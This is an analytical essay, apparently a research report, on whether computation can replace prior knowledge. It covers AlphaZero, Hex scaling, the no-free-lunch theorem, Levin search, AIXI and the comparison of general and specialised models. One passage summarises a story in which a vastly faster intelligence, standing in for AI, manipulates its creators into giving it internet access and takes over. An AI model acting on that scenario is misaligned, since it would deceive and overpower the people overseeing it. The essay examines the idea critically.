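The design of the network mattered much more. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same self-play games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points. Using one network for both moves and values, instead of two, added about another 600. Neither change involved new knowledge of Go. Earlier self-play programs, such as NeuroGo and RLGO, had reached only a weak amateur level, so self-play was not enough without a network that could learn from the games.

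### Thinking in advance or at the board

A developer can use computing power to train the network, which improves it permanently, or to work on a problem after training, which is called test-time compute. In a game, test-time compute mostly means a larger search before each move. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training and test-time compute can substitute for each other in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex suits this experiment because the board can be any size.

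Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest board, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. A hundredfold increase in training would therefore cut the search needed at every move by a factor of about 225. Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training, since search has to solve only one position while training has to prepare for all of them.

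Conversely, a modestly trained network with a large search can match a better one with a small search. Anyone who tests such a program with little test-time compute will underestimate what it can do with more.

Hex also shows how quickly difficulty grows with board size, even when the rules are known. Each extra row and column multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by about seven. Near-perfect play on the 9 × 9 board took under three hours of training on one graphics card. If the trend continued, a 13 × 13 board would take about 300 days on the same card, and a 19 × 19 board nearly 100,000 years. The 19 × 19 estimate goes far beyond Jones's data, and a program can beat every human while playing far from perfectly. Still, learning by self-play only partly avoided the exponential growth of blind search. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similarly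 regular gains from computing power in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to choose chess moves without searching ahead during play. The chess engine Stockfish estimated the value of every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion training examples. The largest network learned to predict those estimates and played the move with the highest predicted value. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles. Memorization cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

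The network did not search, but it learned from examples produced by Stockfish, which does. Producing them took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time, about 24 years, so most of the searching happened before the game. Even with these examples, the network imitated Stockfish imperfectly. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among chess programs, and the programs' ratings appear below with those of AlphaGo Zero. Leela Chess Zero is built on AlphaZero's method.

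| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network scores every legal move | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | not applicable | 2,299 | not applicable |

Ratings in Go and chess are on different scales. Search added less in chess, perhaps because the chess programs ran only 400 simulations per move and because frequent draws compress strong players' ratings. But it helped every program, including Leela, whose network was already stronger than the transformer. Stockfish scored 2,711 when it searched for 50 milliseconds per legal move, as it had when producing the examples. The transformer was rated 2,895 against people but 2,299 against other programs, so it still had plenty of room to improve after beating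 humans at fast chess.

Networks have improved since then. The Leela team's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network of 240 million parameters built for playing strength rather than to copy a search program. It recognises some "fortresses", positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. A search has trouble proving such a draw because the stronger side can keep trying for dozens of moves, but a network can learn what the position looks like. Stored knowledge can therefore solve some problems that a deeper search of ordinary size cannot.

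### Learning the rules as well

AlphaZero's world model came from the rules, but DeepMind's next program, MuZero, had to learn one. As *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes, MuZero converts what it observes, such as a Go board or the screen of a video game, into an internal state. It learns to predict how each possible action will change that state, which actions look good, and how well the game will turn out. Its search uses these predictions to look ahead.

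MuZero can plan well without its model reproducing the screen, so the model can ignore details that don't affect the score, such as the colour of the sky in a video game. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman performance in chess, shogi and Go. It also set a new record on a collection of Atari games, where planning methods had previously done poorly because they lacked a usable model.

MuZero therefore removes one objection to general planners, that somebody must first tell them how the world works. It supports the claim that a general system can acquire missing knowledge, but it needed a vast amount of practice to do so. It could start a game again whenever it lost, as many times as training required, and every game had a clear score. A player with only a few attempts at a game with unknown rules is in a much harder position.

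### Why games allowed it

Three features of the games explain much of the program's success: it could reset the environment after any mistake, each trial took almost no time or compute, and the rules or the score provided a way to verify results. Self-play also gave the program an opponent that was always exactly as strong as itself, which few other fields offer. Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero's approach applies most directly to zero-sum games in which neither player has hidden information.

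The time each trial takes can by itself determine whether such training is possible. Suppose a task needs 44 million attempts, the number of chess games AlphaZero needed. A thousand computers could finish in about twelve hours if each attempt were a one-second software test, but a thousand laboratory benches would need more than 800 years if each were a week-long cell culture. This comparison applies only to learning from scratch, because a system already trained on textbooks might need far fewer attempts.

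Trials that are easy to run are of little use if nobody can score them. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes that AlphaGo had well-defined rewards, whereas language agents, meaning language models that act through software tools, often get no reliable reward. It proposes training them on the consequences of their own actions instead. This can teach an agent what a button on a website does, but not whether pressing it was a good idea. *Echo* (2026) describes the same gap in digital workplaces, where an agent sees that its action changed something but has no automatic way to tell whether the change served the user's purpose. It proposes learning from users' corrections, which means relying on human judgement again.

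### The "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI should follow AlphaZero's example far beyond games. Agents would gain superhuman abilities mostly from their own experience rather than human data. They would learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world rather than people's opinions of their answers. A health assistant, for example, could track someone's sleep for months and keep adjusting its advice.

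*The Era of Experience* mainly argues that AI systems are running out of new things to learn from human data. According to a passage that Crouse (2025) quotes in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, the knowledge extracted from this data is "rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science. The contest between AlphaGo Zero and the network trained on human games supports this argument, since imitation did hold that network back. But developers can also start with human data and add trial and error afterwards, as they did with the first AlphaGo and now do with language models. Systems trained this way are not limited to what human text can teach.

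Measured rewards would solve only part of the problem. The sleep assistant gets one score each morning, and it cannot repeat the same night with different advice. The score also may not measure what matters, since advice that lengthens sleep could leave the person more tired. Mathematics with a computer proof checker and programming with good tests are much more like board games in these respects.

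David Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. In September it confirmed six senior hires, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II. Adshead (2026) reported in June, in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, that the company had also arranged to use Google's computing hardware.

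*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, explains the company's plan from the point of view of Sequoia, one of its lead investors. Ineffable Intelligence wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. This would repeat AlphaZero's achievement without a board, given rules or a certain result. News about the company has so far covered its funding, staff and computing power, but no research results that would show whether the plan works.

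If it does work, removing dangerous material from the training data would offer no protection, because the system would never have learned from human data. Its developers would have to control which environments it could practise in.

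## What does theory say about solving problems without prior knowledge?

A system that never saw human data would still start with assumptions, because its designers would have to choose a network and a learning rule. AlphaGo Zero gained hundreds of rating points when DeepMind changed only the network. Theorists call a learner's starting assumptions its prior, which determines which hypotheses it treats as likely before it sees any data. Mathematicians have worked out how well a searcher can do when its prior favours no hypothesis, and how well it can do with unlimited computing power.

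### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, asked whether one search method can be better than another when the searcher knows nothing about the problem. Their setting has three parts:

- A problem is a function f that gives a score to every candidate solution. The numbers of candidates and possible scores are both finite, so the number of possible problems is finite too.
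- An algorithm a looks at the candidates it has tested so far, with their scores, and picks a new one to test.
- After m tests, the algorithm has seen a list of m scores, d.

The theorem is that, for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any m and any list d,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over all possible problems f. Averaged over every problem, all algorithms are equally likely to see any given list of scores. They therefore perform equally well on any measure that depends only on the scores.

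An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin (1) or is empty (0), so there are eight possible problems. Alice opens the boxes from left to right. Bob opens the middle box first, then the left one if he found a coin and the right one if he didn't.

| Contents of the boxes | Alice's first two results | Bob's first two results |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 |
| 001 | 00 | 01 |
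| 010 | 01 | 10 |
| 011 | 01 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 00 |
| 101 | 10 | 01 |
| 110 | 11 | 11 |
| 111 | 11 | 11 |

Bob does better in some rows and Alice in others, but each of the four possible results appears exactly twice in each column. Bob gains nothing by reacting to what he finds, because over all eight problems a coin in one box is no evidence about the other boxes.

Now suppose that whoever hides the coins always uses two neighbouring boxes. Only 110 and 011 remain. Bob finds a coin in his first box every time, and Alice does so half the time. If the hider never uses the middle box, Bob wastes his first turn every time. Wolpert and Macready put this in general form:

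P(d | m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, a) × P(f)

The first factor describes only the algorithm, while the second, P(f), is the probability of meeting each problem and describes only the world. An algorithm does well when the two match. Without some match, hill climbing, which always moves towards better scores, is no better at finding a high score than a method that always moves towards worse ones.

The theorem counts tests but not the computing time between them, which can be unlimited. It also assumes that a searcher can learn about a candidate only by testing it. Wolpert and Macready exclude methods that use the structure of partly built solutions, and alpha-beta pruning in chess is a similar case.

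### Why some general methods work anyway

The theorem's average gives every possible problem equal weight, and almost all of those problems are noise. With 1,000 boxes, for example, each arrangement of coins is a string of 1,000 bits. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a string with a pattern has a program much shorter than itself. There are far fewer short programs than strings, so fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

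Photographs, text and weather records are highly compressible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the built-in preferences of neural networks suit this structure well. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) discusses a related criticism, that weighting all possible problems equally is a worst-case assumption for learning. If every possible problem were equally likely, a learner could never use what it had seen to predict what it hadn't.

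In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) answers that he never meant to recommend weighting all problems equally. Knowing that some problems are more likely than others does not justify any particular algorithm, because the likelier problems might favour a different one. He imagines two scientists with the same set of learning methods. One uses whichever method best predicts data held back from training, and the other uses whichever predicts it worst. Averaged over all problems, they do equally well. Practically everyone would trust the first scientist, but nobody has written down the assumption about the world that justifies this trust.

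That is a serious gap in the justification for general methods, but it is weak evidence that they will fail. The first scientist's approach has a very good record, and one self-play algorithm mastered chess, shogi and Go. The theorem does rule out a method that succeeds through intelligence alone, without assumptions that happen to fit the world.

A few practical problems resemble the theorem's uniform draw. If a computer picks a password at random, no order of guessing is better than any other, however intelligent the guesser. A password that a person made up is much easier to guess, because people favour names, dates and keyboard patterns. An attacker can also stop guessing and look for a way around the login page, which is a different problem with much more structure.

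### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search method for the opposite situation, where the searcher has all the information it needs, including a fast way to check solutions, but doesn't know which program would find one. As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Levin search runs every possible program at once, checks each output, and stops at the first correct answer. A program l bits long gets a 2^−l share of the computing time, so each extra bit halves its share.

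If some program p solves the problem, Levin search will finish within

2^l(p) × (running time of p + time to check its answer).

The factor 2^l(p) depends on the length of the solver, not on the size of the problem. In that sense, Levin search is as fast as the best possible solver, up to a constant factor. It is the purest version of the idea that search can replace knowledge, because it requires no knowledge of the field.

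The constant is what makes it impractical. Suppose that the solver needs a million steps and the computer performs 10^18 steps per second, about as many as a leading supercomputer. If the solver is 10 bits long, the overhead is a factor of about 1,000 and the search ends almost instantly. If the solver is 100 bits long, and nothing shorter works, the factor is

2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30

and the search could take 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. A hundred bits is roughly a dozen characters of text. Most useful programs are far longer.

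The same formula can be used to estimate how much search time prior knowledge saves. Suppose the computer already has a library of routines for the field, and with these the solver takes only 40 bits to write. The factor falls to about a trillion, and the search takes about one second instead of 40 billion years. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, a practical 2004 descendant of Levin search, takes advantage of this by reusing programs it found for earlier tasks. It learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs.

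Hutter replaced the enormous factor with a factor of five. His algorithm also searches for mathematical proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and it spends most of its running time on the fastest program it has found so far. But it has to find the proof first, which adds a fixed amount of time that doubles with every extra bit of the proof's length. Hutter calls the resulting constants "tremendous". He also notes that the method doesn't help with poorly specified problems, which would include most of what a planner has to do among people.

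### AIXI

Levin search solves one stated problem. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts in an unknown world. It works in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule by which it chooses its action in cycle k:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

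It is easiest to read from the right:

- q is a program that could be the world. It takes AIXI's actions as input and produces observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has seen so far, together with the possible future under consideration.
- 2^−ℓ(q) is the weight of such a program, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Shorter programs count for more, so AIXI prefers simple explanations. This is its prior.
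- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the final cycle, m.
- The alternating maxima and sums are the planning. AIXI averages over what the world might do after each action and assumes that it will itself choose the best action at every later step.

Suppose that only two programs fit AIXI's observations, one of 10 bits and one of 13 bits. AIXI gives the shorter one eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. It must pull one of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct, the right lever gives a reward of 10 if the longer program is correct, and otherwise the reward is 0. The expected rewards are 0.89 for the left lever and 1.11 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever, even though it assigns the shorter program a much higher probability.

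AIXI learns by dropping programs that fail to match its observations. Hutter describes it as "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world. He adds that a robot controlled by AIXI would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery.

Nobody can build AIXI, even with an unlimited budget. To find the programs that fit its history, AIXI would have to determine what every program outputs, but some run forever without producing anything, and no general procedure can identify them all. A program can still approach some incomputable quantities by revising its answer until it settles on the right one. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that this method cannot find AIXI's choices, although it can find those of a nearly optimal version.

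*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier account of the theory by Hutter, describes a computable version that searches only programs up to a length l and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Its computing time grows as t × 2^l, which is exponential in program length, as with Levin search. Researchers have built cruder approximations, and Hutter reports that one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a small version of poker without being given the rules. These are very small environments, and the program learned them by searching a much narrower range of explanations than AIXI would.

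Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use AIXI as a reference point in *From AGI to ASI*, treating it as the upper end of a scale of machine intelligence that increasingly capable systems might approach. They also point out that AIXI is optimal on average across all computable tasks, so a more specialised learner, such as a large transformer, may do better on a particular set of tasks.

### How a bad prior can ruin AIXI

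The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One programming language might have a single command for something that takes a page in another. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Many researchers hoped the same would hold for AIXI.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a universal prior, which gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, does not guarantee that an agent will act well. They take any fixed way of behaving that a computer could follow, however foolish, and construct a programming language in which one particular world has a very short program. That world behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen behaviour, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it.

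In Leike and Hutter's construction, the punishing world has a probability of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, that is about 99 percent, and all the other worlds share the remaining 1 percent. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so AIXI expects less than 0.01 from disobeying, even if it would get the maximum reward in all those other worlds. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying, it obeys. While it does, the punishing world predicts the same observations as the normal ones, so no amount of experience lowers the 99 percent.

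In one of the paper's examples, the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. With a bad enough prior, AIXI gets only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. One of the paper's formal results is titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a prior that prevents the time-limited version of AIXI from doing anything.

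These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. Accepting only languages that translate easily into a standard one would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to choose the standard. The bad languages are also not very unusual. With ε at 0.01, ordinary programs need to be only seven bits longer in the bad language than in the good one.

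AIXI would escape if it occasionally tried something else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one remedy, Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter observe that an agent with a strong guarantee of learning must sometimes take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If some mistakes are permanent, the agent may learn the truth too late to benefit from it.

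Even an agent with infinite computing power depends on assumptions it did not get from thinking. If its prior is bad, it can do worse than an agent with a well-chosen prior and a modest computer.

### Lack of computation and lack of information

A chess player who can't find the best move lacks computation, while an intruder who doesn't know a server's password lacks information. Bayes' rule makes the distinction exact. For two hypotheses A and B and some data D,

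P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D | A) / P(D | B).

The data affect the odds only through the last ratio. If A and B predict the data equally well, that ratio equals 1 and the odds stay equal to the prior odds, even for a reasoner with a million times the computing power. The reasoner can still prefer the simpler hypothesis, but that preference comes from its prior and not from the data.

Suppose a web server shows the same login page whether or not its administrator installed last month's security update. Sending a request that the old and new versions handle differently reveals within a second whether the update is installed, which studying the page more closely cannot do.

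Computation does help in two ways. People often fail to notice what their theories predict, and a better reasoner may find that two hypotheses make different predictions about data already collected. It can also design more informative experiments, and so need fewer of them. How much a fast reasoner gains depends on how quickly and cheaply it can run the experiments that decide between hypotheses, so it usually gains less in biology than in software.

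### The falling apple

The best-known argument that a superior intelligence could learn a lot from little data is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, sending a message to an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The message arrives at one bit per second and is a series of pictures, about ten years apart. By the third picture, physicists have worked out a good part of the laws of the senders' universe. Eventually humanity learns the senders' psychology, persuades them to give it access to their internet and takes over, all within three days of the senders' time. The senders represent people who have built a much faster and smarter AI.

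Yudkowsky then claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but repeated halving narrows the possibilities quickly. According to one commenter, he puts the complexity of the laws of physics at about 500 bits, so 500 perfectly informative bits could in principle pick them out. One uncompressed frame from a basic 640 × 480 webcam contains about 7.4 million bits. Most of them are redundant, but there are so many that counting bits gives no reason to think the feat impossible. Yudkowsky adds that people tend to assume a limit must be close to what they are used to, and that Einstein came nowhere near it. The mathematics of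 curved space also existed before Einstein needed it, so someone can invent the equations without any data about gravity.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that most of the bits in those frames don't help to choose between theories. The frames show an apple accelerating downwards, which many theories predict. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground might exert a constant force, or attract things through some unseen property like electric charge. The whole scene might also be a computer simulation, and titotal's own example pictures of an apple and some grass were simulated.

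A video of two falling apples would seem to count against Newton, because the apples fall side by side and not towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of two or three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by gravity, the observer has to suppose that an object about 10^25 times as massive as the apple is out of view. Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Astronomers did it with precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight bending past the sun during an eclipse. According to titotal, this is why physics needed instruments that isolate one variable at a time.

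The best answer appears in the comments on titotal's post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* One commenter points out that general relativity predicts the same fall as Newton's theory, to any precision a webcam could measure. The frames therefore can't count against general relativity, and the choice between the two theories depends on which is simpler. Newton's law seems simpler to people and is certainly easier to program, but the length of a simulation's code is a poor measure of a law's simplicity. A mind that had spent lifetimes studying the geometry of curved space might find Einstein's equations just as natural.

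This answer preserves the claim that general relativity would be on the list, but to make it the commenter concedes titotal's main point, that the frames do not distinguish between the theories. The commenter also expressly declines to defend the figure of three frames. In reply, titotal agreed that Einstein's theory may be simpler for somebody who already knows about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light. The observer with the webcam lacks this knowledge, which Einstein got from other people's experiments.

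Another commenter argues that a hypothesis in AIXI has to explain the pixels, so besides the laws of physics it must describe a planet, an apple, a camera and the way light becomes numbers. That description is probably much longer than the laws, so AIXI might favour a world whose laws are stranger but produce the picture more simply.

Inventing general relativity mostly takes computation, and Yudkowsky is probably right that a vast intelligence could do it with very little data. But finding out that the theory is true takes information that a falling apple doesn't provide. A planner needs to know whether a theory is true, because a plan that relies on one of the thousands of theories that fit the data will usually fail.

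As titotal acknowledges, any real AI would have far more information than this one. Current models are trained on the results of centuries of experiments, and researchers can measure how far reasoning gets beyond existing knowledge by training language models only on old text. The people in Yudkowsky's story also have more than the pictures to work from. They get internet access and read the senders' physics papers before they build anything in the senders' world, so their takeover depends on acquiring knowledge quickly rather than on doing without it.

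## Do general models overtake specialised ones as they grow?

A large language model starts with much of what people have published, unlike the observer of the falling apple. If such models also overtake systems built for a single field, ordinary progress could make a model dangerous in a field its developers never worked on. If specialised systems keep their lead, a dangerous ability is more likely to require deliberate work, which a developer could choose not to do. So far, general models have done best in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and results in other fields are mixed.

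### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of the task. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make adding knowledge almost the only way to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, a method that can use the extra computation overtakes one that can't. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

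The essay's examples include chess, Go and a speech recognition contest that the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that used less knowledge of speech and more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks replaced these programs and kept only a few built-in assumptions, such as that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image.

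Sutton objects to people putting knowledge in by hand, but he doesn't claim that knowledge is unnecessary. A network that recognises speech has learned a great deal about speech sounds. In the essay, he calls for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

Sutton also doesn't claim that one model trained on everything will beat a model trained on one task. AlphaZero strongly supports his view, yet each trained player knew only one game. His examples are almost entirely about whether people write the knowledge or a program learns it, which is a separate question from whether the program learns one field or many. His prediction also has no date, so a specialised system that leads today can't refute it, and it is little help in judging whether next year's model will be dangerous.

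Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue for narrow systems in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They say that a system that spends a fixed budget on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same budget over many, and that a budget spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for any of them. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem in support.

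The argument is sound if the tasks have nothing in common. But if practice at algebra also improves a model's physics, a broad model needs less separate training in physics. Budgets are also very unequal in practice, because a company can spend much more on a model it sells to customers in every field than on one for a single profession. Goldfeder and colleagues would themselves judge an AI system by how quickly it learns a new task rather than how many tasks it can already do. That is a good measure for safety too, since a general model that performs worse than specialised ones may still be dangerous if it can catch up within days.

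### A contest in programming

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a general model with a version specialised for one contest. OpenAI started with o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. To create the specialised version, o1-ioi, it trained o1 further on hard programming problems and built a strategy for choosing which answers to submit at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

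The strategy had five steps:

1. Split each problem into the subtasks that earn points, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model generate 256 random test inputs for each subtask, along with programs that check whether those inputs are valid.
3. Group together all programs that give the same outputs on every test.
4. Rank the groups using a learned score and penalties for errors, with weights tuned on problems from earlier years.
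5. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The later model o3 was trained with more reinforcement learning and used none of this machinery. OpenAI gave it each problem as a whole, sampled 1,024 answers and submitted the 50 that took the most computation.

The company also ran its models through simulated contests from the website CodeForces, where ratings work much as they do in chess:

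| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra programming training only | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3, no hand-designed strategy | 2,724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, and most of the gain came from selecting answers rather than from the extra training. The next general model was rated 510 points higher than the specialised one, enough to finish ahead of it about 95 percent of the time.

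At the IOI, o1-ioi competed under the same conditions as the human contestants and scored 213 out of 600, close to the median. OpenAI later tested o3 on the same six problems, and it scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

o3 had also learned some of the discarded strategy through reinforcement learning. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the outputs of the two. OpenAI's engineers had designed a more elaborate check of this kind for o1-ioi.

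The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi is good evidence that a later general model can overtake an earlier specialised one, but OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1 and didn't report how o3 would have done with the o1-ioi strategy added. o3 had also been trained in programming. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can do without contest-specific engineering, but not that a model can do without practice in the field.

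Later work suggests that such engineering still helps people who lack the strongest model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b with a strategy much like o1-ioi's. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each group in turn. This was enough for a gold medal at the 2025 IOI, the first for a model that anyone can download.

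*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) separates the contributions of training and strategy. One model initially scored 130 points on the 2025 problems. Training on worked examples raised its score to 280, and reinforcement learning raised it to 291. Five rounds of refining its answers during the contest brought it to 468, above the gold threshold of 438. Specialisation therefore more than tripled the score of a model that had been far from a medal. This is consistent with Sutton's essay, in which he grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. The short term matters for safety because a group with a weaker model and good engineering may match the leading general model of a year earlier.

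OpenAI also tested whether the gains in programming contests carried over to ordinary software work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, o1 scored 8.6 percentage points higher than its preview version, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. None of the models used a special test-time strategy. Better reasoning evidently helped with both kinds of programming, although the two are similar.

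### Mathematics

Specialised systems led in mathematics only briefly. In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 was built for geometry. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Google's model had received additional training in theorem proving, so its score doesn't reflect general ability alone.

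In May 2026 a general model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A plain square grid gives about 2n pairs, and a carefully scaled grid gives slightly more. He conjectured that in any arrangement the number of pairs could grow only a little faster than n. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

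OpenAI (2026) says it had not trained this model specifically for mathematics, set it up to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem in particular. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. Outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it.

The solution came from algebraic number theory, a field distant from discrete geometry. Erdős's scaled grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and proved that suitable systems exist using theorems that specialists already knew. Few people had thought those theorems relevant to points in a plane. Breadth itself was an advantage here, because a system trained only on discrete geometry would have lacked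 the tools.

The model's search still drew on existing knowledge, however. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers as saying that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". The model added the connection and the long argument needed to make it work.

OpenAI followed this in October with a much larger release from an internal model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counts 372 families of related results from roughly 4,000 problems attempted, or about one family for every eleven problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that a result took, on average, the equivalent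 of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful consumer service. The model failed on most of the problems, but a low success rate is no great obstacle when each result takes so little computation.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result needed much more human help. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's general-purpose model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated, expert-guided work, in contrast to OpenAI's single prompts. Quanta Magazine likewise judges that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of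 the person guiding the model.

Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One specialist told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short description "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

Checking such a proof means answering four questions, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out a week earlier: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Within a day, volunteers from the Lean community had confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement in Lean's mathematical library and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude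 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million declarations on which those theorems depend.

These checks establish that the hypothesis is true without explaining why. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's guide to the argument, written with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

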